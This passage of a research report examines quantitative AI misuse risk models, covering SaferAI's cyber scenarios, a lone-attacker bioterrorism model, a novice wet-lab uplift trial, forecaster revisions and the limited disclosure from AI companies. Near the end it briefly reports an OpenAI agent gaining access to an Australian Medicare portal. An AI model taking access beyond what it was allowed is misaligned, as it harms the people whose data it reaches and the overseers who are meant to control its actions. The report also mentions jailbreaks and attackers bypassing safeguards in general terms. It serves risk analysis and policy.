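If the errors all move together, the range is $3.1 million to $249 million. The average loss is about $35 million when the errors are independent and $68 million when they move together, although the middle estimate is $27.7 million in both cases. Assuming independence without checking can therefore make the range too narrow and the average loss too low.

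Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models assume the factors are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. An AI system that helps with one step of an attack will probably help with others. Estimating the correlations is a lot of work, though, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

The example also shows that better evidence about harm would reduce the uncertainty more than better evidence about success. Learning the exact multiplier for success would lower the combined factor only from 3.1 to 2.9, while learning the exact multiplier for harm would lower it to 2.5. A better hacking benchmark would mostly reduce uncertainty about the multiplier for success.

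### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The most detailed attempt at such a model is a cyber study published in December 2025 by SaferAI, a nonprofit working on AI risk management. The study follows the six steps that Murray and colleagues set out.

The first step is to choose scenarios. SaferAI sorted attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and combined them with types of target and attack. It kept nine combinations, including phishing by hobbyists, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by states. One criterion was that AI should provide some noticeable help.

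Next, SaferAI broke each scenario into the four factors above, and broke the chance of success into steps. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad aims, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. An attack succeeds only if every included step does, so the chance of success is a product in which each term assumes success at the step before:

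$$p=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n$$

When a model multiplies the success rates of an attack's steps, the weakest step matters most. If three steps succeed 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, the attack succeeds 8.1% of the time. Doubling the 10% doubles the total, while making the first two steps certain raises it only to 10%.

For the third step, SaferAI compiled a baseline without AI from police, government and industry data, and had a specialist review it. For the fourth, SaferAI searched more than 20 benchmarks for indicators of how useful an AI system would be to an attacker. It chose Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests how well a system can deceive people, though phishing is mostly deception.

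The fifth step turns benchmark results into risk factors. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part. They answered questions of the form "if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to this difficulty, how likely would they be to succeed at this step?" Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and gave a second, final set. (Estimating in rounds, with feedback in between, is known as the Delphi method.)

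One scenario has ten factors, each with five difficulty levels, so every expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to make. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. SaferAI could afford it for only one scenario, in which a mid-level criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. For the other eight, it simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists.

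In the last step, SaferAI fitted a curve to each expert's answers and combined the curves. It used beta distributions for probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used a related curve whose mean is

$$\frac{\text{lowest}+4\times\text{best guess}+\text{highest}}{6}$$

SaferAI arranged the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. It then used Monte Carlo sampling to get a distribution of annual damage. In each of many runs, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values together. Because each run used only one expert's curves, an expert who was pessimistic about everything produced some very bad outcomes, so the model captures a little of the correlation that it otherwise leaves out.

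### What the cyber model found

With AI systems as good as the best of late 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by hobbyists. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because SaferAI chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, and human experts provided estimates for only one of the nine.

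The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease seems to have come about because the baselines had long upper tails, which the simulated experts often replaced with narrow, symmetrical ranges. Suppose the baseline is a best guess of 2 with a range from 1 to 12, which has a mean of 3.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps slightly might answer 2.2 with a range from 1.5 to 3, which has a mean of 2.2. The best guess would rise by 10%, but the mean would fall by 37%.

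No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, although attempts per attacker was never the largest. The hardest step also changed with AI. In the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, attackers without AI were more likely to fail at gaining higher access rights than at moving from one machine to another. With AI from late 2025, they were more likely to fail at moving between machines. Companies that divided their security budgets based on the earlier pattern may want to reconsider how they spend them.

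The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI system became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

SaferAI compared human and simulated experts in the one scenario that both estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as theirs. The simulated experts also agreed more with each other and put less weight on extreme outcomes. The mean of the humans' distribution lay above its 75th percentile because a few very bad outcomes contributed a large share of the expected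 damage.

If the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, their estimates are too low and too confident. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every difficulty level. But the simulated experts sometimes predicted *less* help from a system that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt specified that it could also solve all the easier ones. A follow-up by other researchers, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), studies how to evaluate simulated panels rather than estimating risk.

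SaferAI calls its results illustrative and warns readers not to use its estimates directly for decisions without further validation. It considers the estimates useful for comparisons, such as judging which attack steps deserve attention first.

They are also getting old. The study took scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench as the "state of the art". By the end of 2025 the best Cybench score was 82%, the result that had surprised forecasters in the AI Digest survey. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then substantially exceeded that trend. SaferAI also modelled a hypothetical system that could solve the hardest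 tasks it had selected from both benchmarks, and this is probably now the better guide to the frontier.

### A lone attacker and an epidemic

The same approach works for harms that have never happened, but the inputs are much harder to estimate. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, models one narrow scenario in which a single person or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic.

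His model has six parameters: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make such a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the number who would try in a year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. He estimates them from past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists.

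The hypothetical AI scenario assumes that a randomised trial finds AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. Under these assumptions and without new safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, though in nearly every year the actual number would be zero.

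Righetti's inputs show what produces the sevenfold increase:

| Group | People | Share able to make the virus | Would try each year, per million who are able | Growth in the group's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 2-fold |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 22-fold |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 20-fold |

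(The last column is the product of the changes in the two before it. The share whom the authorities would stop is the same in both scenarios, so it drops out.)

For the total to grow only sevenfold, the group whose risk doubles must have started with most of the risk. These growth figures imply that the biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI and a fifth with it, so the typical attacker in Righetti's AI scenario is no longer a trained biologist. These shares are approximate because the inputs are rounded, and multiplying them out reproduces his totals only roughly.

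In the same calculation, if AI raised people's skills but didn't make anyone more willing to try, the probability would rise to about 0.6% instead of 1.0%. If AI doubled willingness in the two larger groups without adding any skill, the probability would rise to about 0.2%. Most of the increase therefore depends on how many people AI teaches to do the laboratory work, which a trial can at least begin to measure. If a trial found a gain of two percentage points instead of ten, the estimated risk from graduates would grow 6-fold instead of 22-fold.

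The level of risk, unlike its relative increase, depends on figures that no trial can supply. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20% (range 10% to 40%) and deaths in that event at 2.5 million (range 100,000 to 10 million). AI changes neither figure in his model, so they don't affect the sevenfold ratio, but doubling either would double the expected deaths in both scenarios. Because such epidemics are rare, decades without one rule out few estimates of the risk.

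Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year without the AI scenario and 0.6% with it, or 2,000 and 8,000 expected deaths. Their agreement with Righetti is somewhat reassuring, but they were assessing his structure and had seen his numbers, which may have pulled their estimates closer to his. The next section covers forecasts from a larger and more independent panel.

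### What attackers want, as a number

Both models need an estimate of human intent. SaferAI's splits it into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Righetti's uses the rate at which people who could make a virus would try. His figures for biologists are 30,000 capable people and 0.3 attempts per million of them a year. These imply about one attempt every 110 years, even before excluding people the authorities would stop, and nobody can measure a rate that low directly.

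Cybercrime is common, but intent is still hard to measure. Criminals don't publish how many campaigns they run or what these cost, and public information tends to be about attacks that worked. Victims can only report attacks they noticed, and they often keep quiet to protect their reputations. If AI makes a type of attack more profitable, more people will take it up, but SaferAI acknowledges that its model doesn't link profitability to the number of attackers.

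A new kind of attack has no baseline. If no hobbyist has ever tried to sabotage a particular kind of industrial plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by the effect of AI assistance still gives zero. The forecaster has to guess an absolute number instead. GovAI has moved towards such cases. Its *Threat Modeling* page lists a July 2026 risk model for AI-assisted computer worms by John Halstead and Righetti, and a report by Matthew van der Merwe on the US power grid. In that report, a catastrophic attack would mean a blackout for about 100 million people lasting roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

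Persistence needs care too. For everyday crime, twice as many attempts means twice the expected harm. For a disaster that needs only one success, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after two attempts and 40% after ten. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If instead one attacker in 20 has the skill to succeed and the rest never will, more attempts by the same attacker add nothing, and the chance stays at 5%. An AI system that helps people learn from failed attempts could give the other 19 a chance of succeeding on later attempts. A benchmark that counts only whether a system solves a task would not measure this effect.

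### Safeguards and release decisions

SaferAI's estimates assume that every attacker in a scenario can fully use the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. SaferAI left out a factor for how much access attackers have because safeguards on even the most advanced models could still be bypassed, but it says this factor will matter more as safeguards improve.

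It is easy to add one. Let $g$ be the share of attackers who get unrestricted use of the system. If those with and without access are otherwise alike,

$$\text{harm}=(1-g)\times\text{harm without AI}+g\times\text{harm with AI}$$

In the made-up example, attackers with full access to AI cause $27.7 million in harm. If safeguards block 75% of attackers, the harm falls to $14.4 million. Safeguards can't reduce it below $10 million, the harm attackers caused before they had AI. Real attackers vary, and those who get past the safeguards are likely to be the more skilled ones, who also do more damage. A safeguard that blocks 75% of attackers may therefore prevent much less than 75% of the added harm.

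A developer's decisions mostly enter the risk model through $g$. Releasing an AI model's weights for anyone to download brings $g$ close to 1 for people with enough computing power, and the developer can't undo the release. Restricting access to vetted customers keeps $g$ low, at least until open models catch up. Outsiders often don't know which the developer will choose, and an average can hide this uncertainty. If $g$ is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the expected harm is $18.9 million, but once the developer decides, it will be either $11.8 million or $25.9 million. Publishing both figures with the probability of each decision would be more useful.

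Release also affects defenders. SaferAI held defences constant, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. In *A Mythos moment*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) find that frontier AI strengthens both attack and defence, but that the costs are unequal and may favour attackers. A developer that gives security teams a new model a few months before anyone else lowers $p$ for all attackers, including those who never use AI. A risk model with static defences leaves out this benefit of early access.

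### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants worried that when data are poor, a more detailed model can give a "false sense of accuracy", because its results are very sensitive to assumptions with little evidence behind them. More detail also means more numbers to guess. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no event that depends on ten other yes-or-no events needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of the ten.

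A reader named Fabien made a related argument in the comments on SaferAI's summary. He would rather tell cybersecurity experts everything known about an AI system and ask them directly how much damage it will do each year. The experts could then allow for things the model omits, such as more attackers taking up a profitable crime, victims spending more on defence as losses mount, or a government stepping in. SaferAI had counted it as an advantage of its method that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, but Fabien thought this was a bad reason to use it. If experts agree on all the narrow questions but not on the total, he wrote, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and the method hides that disagreement in a structure the organisers chose.

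SaferAI replied that the experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about. It also cited a textbook on elicitation, which draws on studies from 1988 to 1996 to argue that breaking a question into parts improves estimates. SaferAI conceded that those studies might not apply here. It added that experts who answer one big question may each have a different scenario in mind, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or are interpreting the question differently. SaferAI would like to compare the two methods but hasn't had the time or money.

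Other studies have asked panels to estimate risk directly, without a factor model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. If the yearly risk is constant, these are equivalent to about 4% and 5% a year. The question isn't specific to cyberattacks, but the institute has done private research on AI and cyber risk and plans to publish some of it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 types of risk would be over five years.

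The 62% may well be a better forecast than any product of ten guesses, but it gives a company or a regulator little to act on, because the panelists could have been thinking of hackers, epidemics or a self-driving lorry. Two experts might both think AI will triple the damage from ransomware, one because she expects three times as many attackers and the other because he expects the same attackers to succeed three times as often. Asking them only for the total would hide their disagreement about what to do, since the first would want to deter newcomers and the second to fix weak defences. Asking for the factors would also give separate predictions about the number of attackers and their success rate, so crime statistics could eventually show which expert was right.

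In SaferAI's results, human and simulated experts nearly agreed on the chance of success at each step but disagreed widely on quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. Without the breakdown, a reader would have seen two very different totals and could not have told that the disagreement was mainly about these quantities, which better hacking tests would do little to resolve.

The critics who charge these models with false precision seem right about the totals, though the reply to them seems right about the factors. A model like Righetti's deserves more trust for the ratio between its two scenarios than for the level of risk in either. His ranges for the two overlap from 0.15% to 1.4%, but that doesn't mean the increase is in doubt. Much of the uncertainty, such as how easily an outbreak spreads, affects both scenarios equally and cancels when one is divided by the other.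 He estimates a sevenfold increase, and his reviewers' medians imply a sixfold one. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that if several models all rank the same safeguard first, that is useful even when their damage estimates are far apart. A legal threshold, however, depends on the level of risk, which either model can estimate only to within about an order of magnitude.

The models' risk estimates may also be too low, because the nine scenarios cover only some of the ways to attack a computer system and Righetti covers only one route to one kind of biological attack. Workshop participants concluded that many current models in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is large enough to act on, but not that a system is safe to release.

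Supporters of these models often point to nuclear power. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes how the US nuclear regulator published the first such study of reactors in 1975 and partly rejected its findings four years later. Yet the study had traced much of the danger to seemingly minor faults, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from faults of that kind. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI models, because engineers can learn how often a valve fails by testing a thousand of them but can't test would-be attackers that way.

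Checking the models against real events would settle more of the dispute. Murray and colleagues argue that if losses hardly change over the next year, that would disprove a forecast of ten times the damage but not a forecast of "significantly" more damage. SaferAI hasn't yet compared its models with incident data. Jackson and colleagues warn that this will be difficult, because sources differ widely in their estimates of damage and incident records seldom show whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes an ordinary part of attackers' work, researchers will also lose the baseline of attacks made without it. They may then be able to measure uplift only by comparing volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't.

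## Expert forecasts of biological misuse, before and after a laboratory trial

Researchers have run one comparison of this kind for biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 volunteers with little laboratory experience attempted some of the work involved in making a virus, half with AI and half without. A panel of 77 forecasters predicted the result and, after learning it, reconsidered their estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

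Forecasters of biological misuse have little else to check their estimates against. Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of breach reports, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the base rate of attempted, sophisticated modern biological attacks at effectively zero.

### A baseline of 0.3% a year

An earlier study, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises, collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They gave the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave it again for a series of scenarios about AI and safeguards. These are some of the experts' medians:

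| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers about AI capabilities were similar.

The second and third rows are in an odd order. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus would be far more alarming than a high test score, yet the experts associated it with a slightly lower risk. The difference may be noise, since a median from 46 people isn't very precise. The experts may also have treated both scenarios as "AI gets dangerous" and multiplied their baseline by four or five.

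The safeguards in the last row are protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to screen customers and orders. Together they remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 90%. But screening would also stop attackers who don't use AI, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from measures by AI companies.

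The experts disagreed a lot, which these medians don't show. The institute's chart gives a 95% confidence interval for each median, which shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how far apart the experts are. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the spread for the later panel of 77. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, or from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100, and estimates that far apart would justify very different policies.

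### A threshold that AI had already reached

The median respondent in the earlier study thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared models with virologists on the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025.

This should matter a great deal to anyone who gave the median answers. If $q$ is the probability she gave to AI reaching the threshold in time, and $r$ is her estimate of the risk if it doesn't, then her baseline should satisfy

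$$0.3\%=q\times1.5\%+(1-q)\times r$$

With $q=5\%$, for example, $r$ is about 0.24%. Once she learns that AI has reached the threshold, $q$ becomes 1 and her estimate should rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

Neither the memo nor the institute's accompanying post, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that anyone told the forecasters about o3 and asked them again. The later panel gives indirect evidence of how they might have answered. Parry and colleagues surveyed it after August 2025, when o3 had been available for months, and asked about a slightly broader event: a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If the earlier conditional forecasts were a good guide to experts' later views, the panel's median forecast should have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

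The two panels may have contained different people, and some people in the second may not have known about the result. Conditional forecasts like these also have a more general problem, because someone asked to imagine an AI that beats expert virologists probably imagines a system that is impressive in many other ways too. When o3 reached the threshold, experts could see that it still made plenty of mistakes, and they might reasonably have decided that the test measured less than they had thought.

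The volunteers in the 2025 trial had access to o3, so the trial gave some direct evidence of how much a model with that test score helps a beginner.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off.

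The volunteers got goals but no instructions for the five tasks. The main measure of success, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Assessors didn't know which group had produced each result.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

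AI looked somewhat more helpful on individual tasks. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, the researchers decided afterwards to pool the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. With it, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For completing all three core tasks, the model's central estimate was 1.32, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4.

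So the trial's results are compatible with anything from AI slightly reducing a novice's chances of success to more than doubling them. But by a standard calculation, the results for the three core tasks are hard to reconcile with an absolute gain of more than about seven percentage points, which is less than the ten-point gain in Righetti's AI scenario.

The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

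### What the forecasters had predicted

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. These were the median predictions for completing all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
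| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The forecast for the AI group was clearly wrong. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 1 in a million. Even at the 16% rate superforecasters predicted, the chance would have been about 1 in 300.

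It's much less clear that the forecasters were wrong about the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. A ratio of 2.3 is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but their ratio was the closest to the researchers' later estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. They greatly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory but may have been roughly right about how much AI would help. However, their ratio is one median divided by another, so it isn't necessarily what a typical virologist believed. The whole trial also had only nine successes, too few to show which group judged the ratio best.

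The groups are also small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. Parry and colleagues consider the ordering robust because it held in more than 75% of the samples they generated by redrawing forecasters at random. But the ordering may have differed in up to a quarter of the samples, and all the samples were judged against the same trial.

Superforecasters tend to expect less change than specialists do, which made them less accurate on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament but more accurate on this trial. Hong and colleagues also point to evidence from social science that forecasters generally overestimate the effects of treatments that researchers test. A forecaster who distrusted large effects would have done well on this trial without knowing any biology.

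The choice of experts matters in a risk model. A model using the virologists' figures would start with more than three times as many capable novices as one using the superforecasters', before adding any effect of AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that when groups of human experts disagree, even their estimates are an uncertain baseline for judging experts simulated by AI.

### A big surprise and a small revision

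Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial best made a similar change. Their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six lowered their estimates, eight kept them and one raised theirs. Their initial median was only a little below everyone else's, given how widely the whole panel disagreed, so skill at predicting the trial was only weakly related to optimism.

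These revisions seem too small at first, because the forecasters had expected about a quarter of the AI group to succeed and about a twentieth did. If a model calculates risk by multiplying the number of capable people by other factors, cutting that number by four-fifths cuts the risk by four-fifths.

But much of the risk doesn't depend on novices. Parry and colleagues' definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and states or trained biologists could cause one without learning anything from a chatbot. The forecast was for 2028, while the trial used models from 2025. A forecaster who expected those models to be useless but their successors to be very helpful would have had no reason to revise her estimate.

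The forecasters' own answers give a rough idea of how much of the risk depends on novices. They estimated the 2028 risk for several imaginary results of a repeat of the trial in 2026:

| Success with AI in the imagined trial | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If $s$ is the success rate with AI in per cent, these answers lie close to the line

$$\text{risk}\approx0.2\%+0.02\%\times s$$

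At a success rate of 5%, novices with AI account for 0.1 percentage points of the risk. The other 0.2 points would remain even if every novice failed, so raising the success rate fivefold, to 25%, only slightly more than doubles the risk.

According to the line, people in the first survey who expected 27% of the AI group to succeed should have put the risk at about 0.7%, and the trial should then have brought them down to 0.3%. But they started at 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the medians may come from different people and the imagined trials used newer models. Still, it suggests that many forecasters hadn't based their original risk estimate on what they thought novices could do. If so, learning that novices did badly would have had little effect on that estimate.

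Besides the trial results, the forecasters saw each other's estimates before answering again, which may explain why some raised theirs. Parry and colleagues found that the estimates were closer together in the second survey, and they credit both kinds of information. These results don't show how much of the new agreement came from evidence and how much from people moving towards the group.

### What forecasters expect from a repeat

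After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed. For a repeat in 2030, they predicted 11%.

The middle half of the panel gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. This range shows the spread of panelists' best guesses and is not a prediction interval. In a group of 77, one extra success adds 1.3 percentage points, so the range spans a difference of about one success. Even if the true success rate were 7%, chance alone would often produce 4% or 10%.

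The forecast for 2030 also seems low. It implies that five years of AI progress will help about one more novice in every 17. Forecasters have so far made errors in both directions on biology. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and then expected it to help novices much more than it did. The trial may have led them to overcorrect for the second error. Parry and colleagues wonder whether the forecasts for future trials will prove too low, as many forecasts of benchmarks have.

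The effect of better models depends on why the AI group failed. They might not help much if the group lacked practical skill that people learn only by doing, but they could make a large difference soon if the group failed because the models gave bad advice.

There is now some evidence that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the volunteers' laboratory notes and conversations with the models for a planning step that needed no practical skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded at the task, compared with a success rate of 21% in the original count.

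Correct advice would not necessarily have doubled the number of successes, because people who made a workable plan despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory. This task was also one of three core tasks, so correcting the advice for it would have raised the overall success rate by less. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. These improvements are a good reason to think a repeat of the trial might exceed the forecasters' 7%.

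Computer-based work also suggests that AI advice can help novices a lot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without a science background and 47 with one on biology questions and programming tasks. According to Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, novices with AI consistently beat those with only the internet, and did better than trained experts on several tests. An AI system can supply most of a written answer, but in a laboratory a beginner has to notice when its advice is wrong and carry out the correct parts by hand.

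### Newer models and more skilled people

Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discusses its limits in a post for METR (2026). A trial of this kind measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. Many volunteers may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a model might have been able to identify the problem from one. Over a longer period, people might also build tools that make the models easier to use. Righetti therefore thinks the trial could underestimate the real danger, though he still takes it as evidence that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

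Other features of the trial could make it overestimate the danger. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the work. An attacker would have to obtain everything and put the whole process together without being noticed. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the successful volunteers could have carried out a complete project alone. They also warn against using the results to estimate the worst the most advanced AI could do.

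The trial provides almost no evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills. An AI system that is of little use to beginners might be very useful to experts, or it might give them only information they already know. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and researchers would have to decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved before.

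In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti would like a trial about every six months, to check whether developers are still interpreting the faster benchmark tests correctly. He adds that this would work only where a developer can strengthen safeguards after release, because a worrying result six months later would come too late for a model that anyone can download.

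A repeat of the same size could probably detect a large change. If 7% of people succeed without AI, a trial with 77 people in each group would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points, which Righetti gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy. The trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a smaller gain, from 7% to 14%.

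## What can be inferred about undisclosed models and plans

AI companies keep most of the evidence about their newest systems private, whereas anyone can read how Active Site ran its laboratory trial and dispute what the result means. Outsiders have to infer what the private evidence shows from what the companies publish and what they let a few invited evaluators report.

### What is missing, and for how long

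The longest known delays in disclosure concern capabilities. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders report that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Delays have tended to be shorter since then. Anthropic published test results for Mythos a month after its staff began using it, though the company had no plans to release the model at the time.

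Developers may never disclose how much compute they used to train a model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the sudden jump in scores with Mythos, found no reliable figure for its training compute and guessed about $10^{27}$ operations based on Anthropic's total computing power. The amount matters because the jump could be a one-off if the training run was unusually large.

Outsiders can't see how widely a company uses its own models. A model may help design its successor long before being launched, or without ever being launched.

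Incidents can also take months to surface. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, and the public learned of it only in September. If every incident took three months to surface, a count covering the past year would miss the most recent ones, about a quarter of the total.

Release plans are slightly different because a company may not have made them yet. If it hasn't decided whether to launch a model in March, there is no launch date to leak.

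### What the usual sources can show

When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a document describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. The card is good evidence about that model on the day of its release, but it usually contains little information about the next one. The developer also chooses which tests to include.

Companies also publish measures of their own progress. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, with people supervising. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the share had been close to zero earlier in the year. The rise is informative if Anthropic rated the work the same way throughout, but it's hard to convert the share into a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and left the rest unchanged, research would go $1/(1-0.26)=1.35$ times as fast. The true effect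 could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude mostly leads tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

Output is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

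Employees' estimates depend on what they think the question means. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people thought AI made them a median of three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, fourfold productivity would mean Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having all its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Few people answering a quick poll have that comparison in mind.

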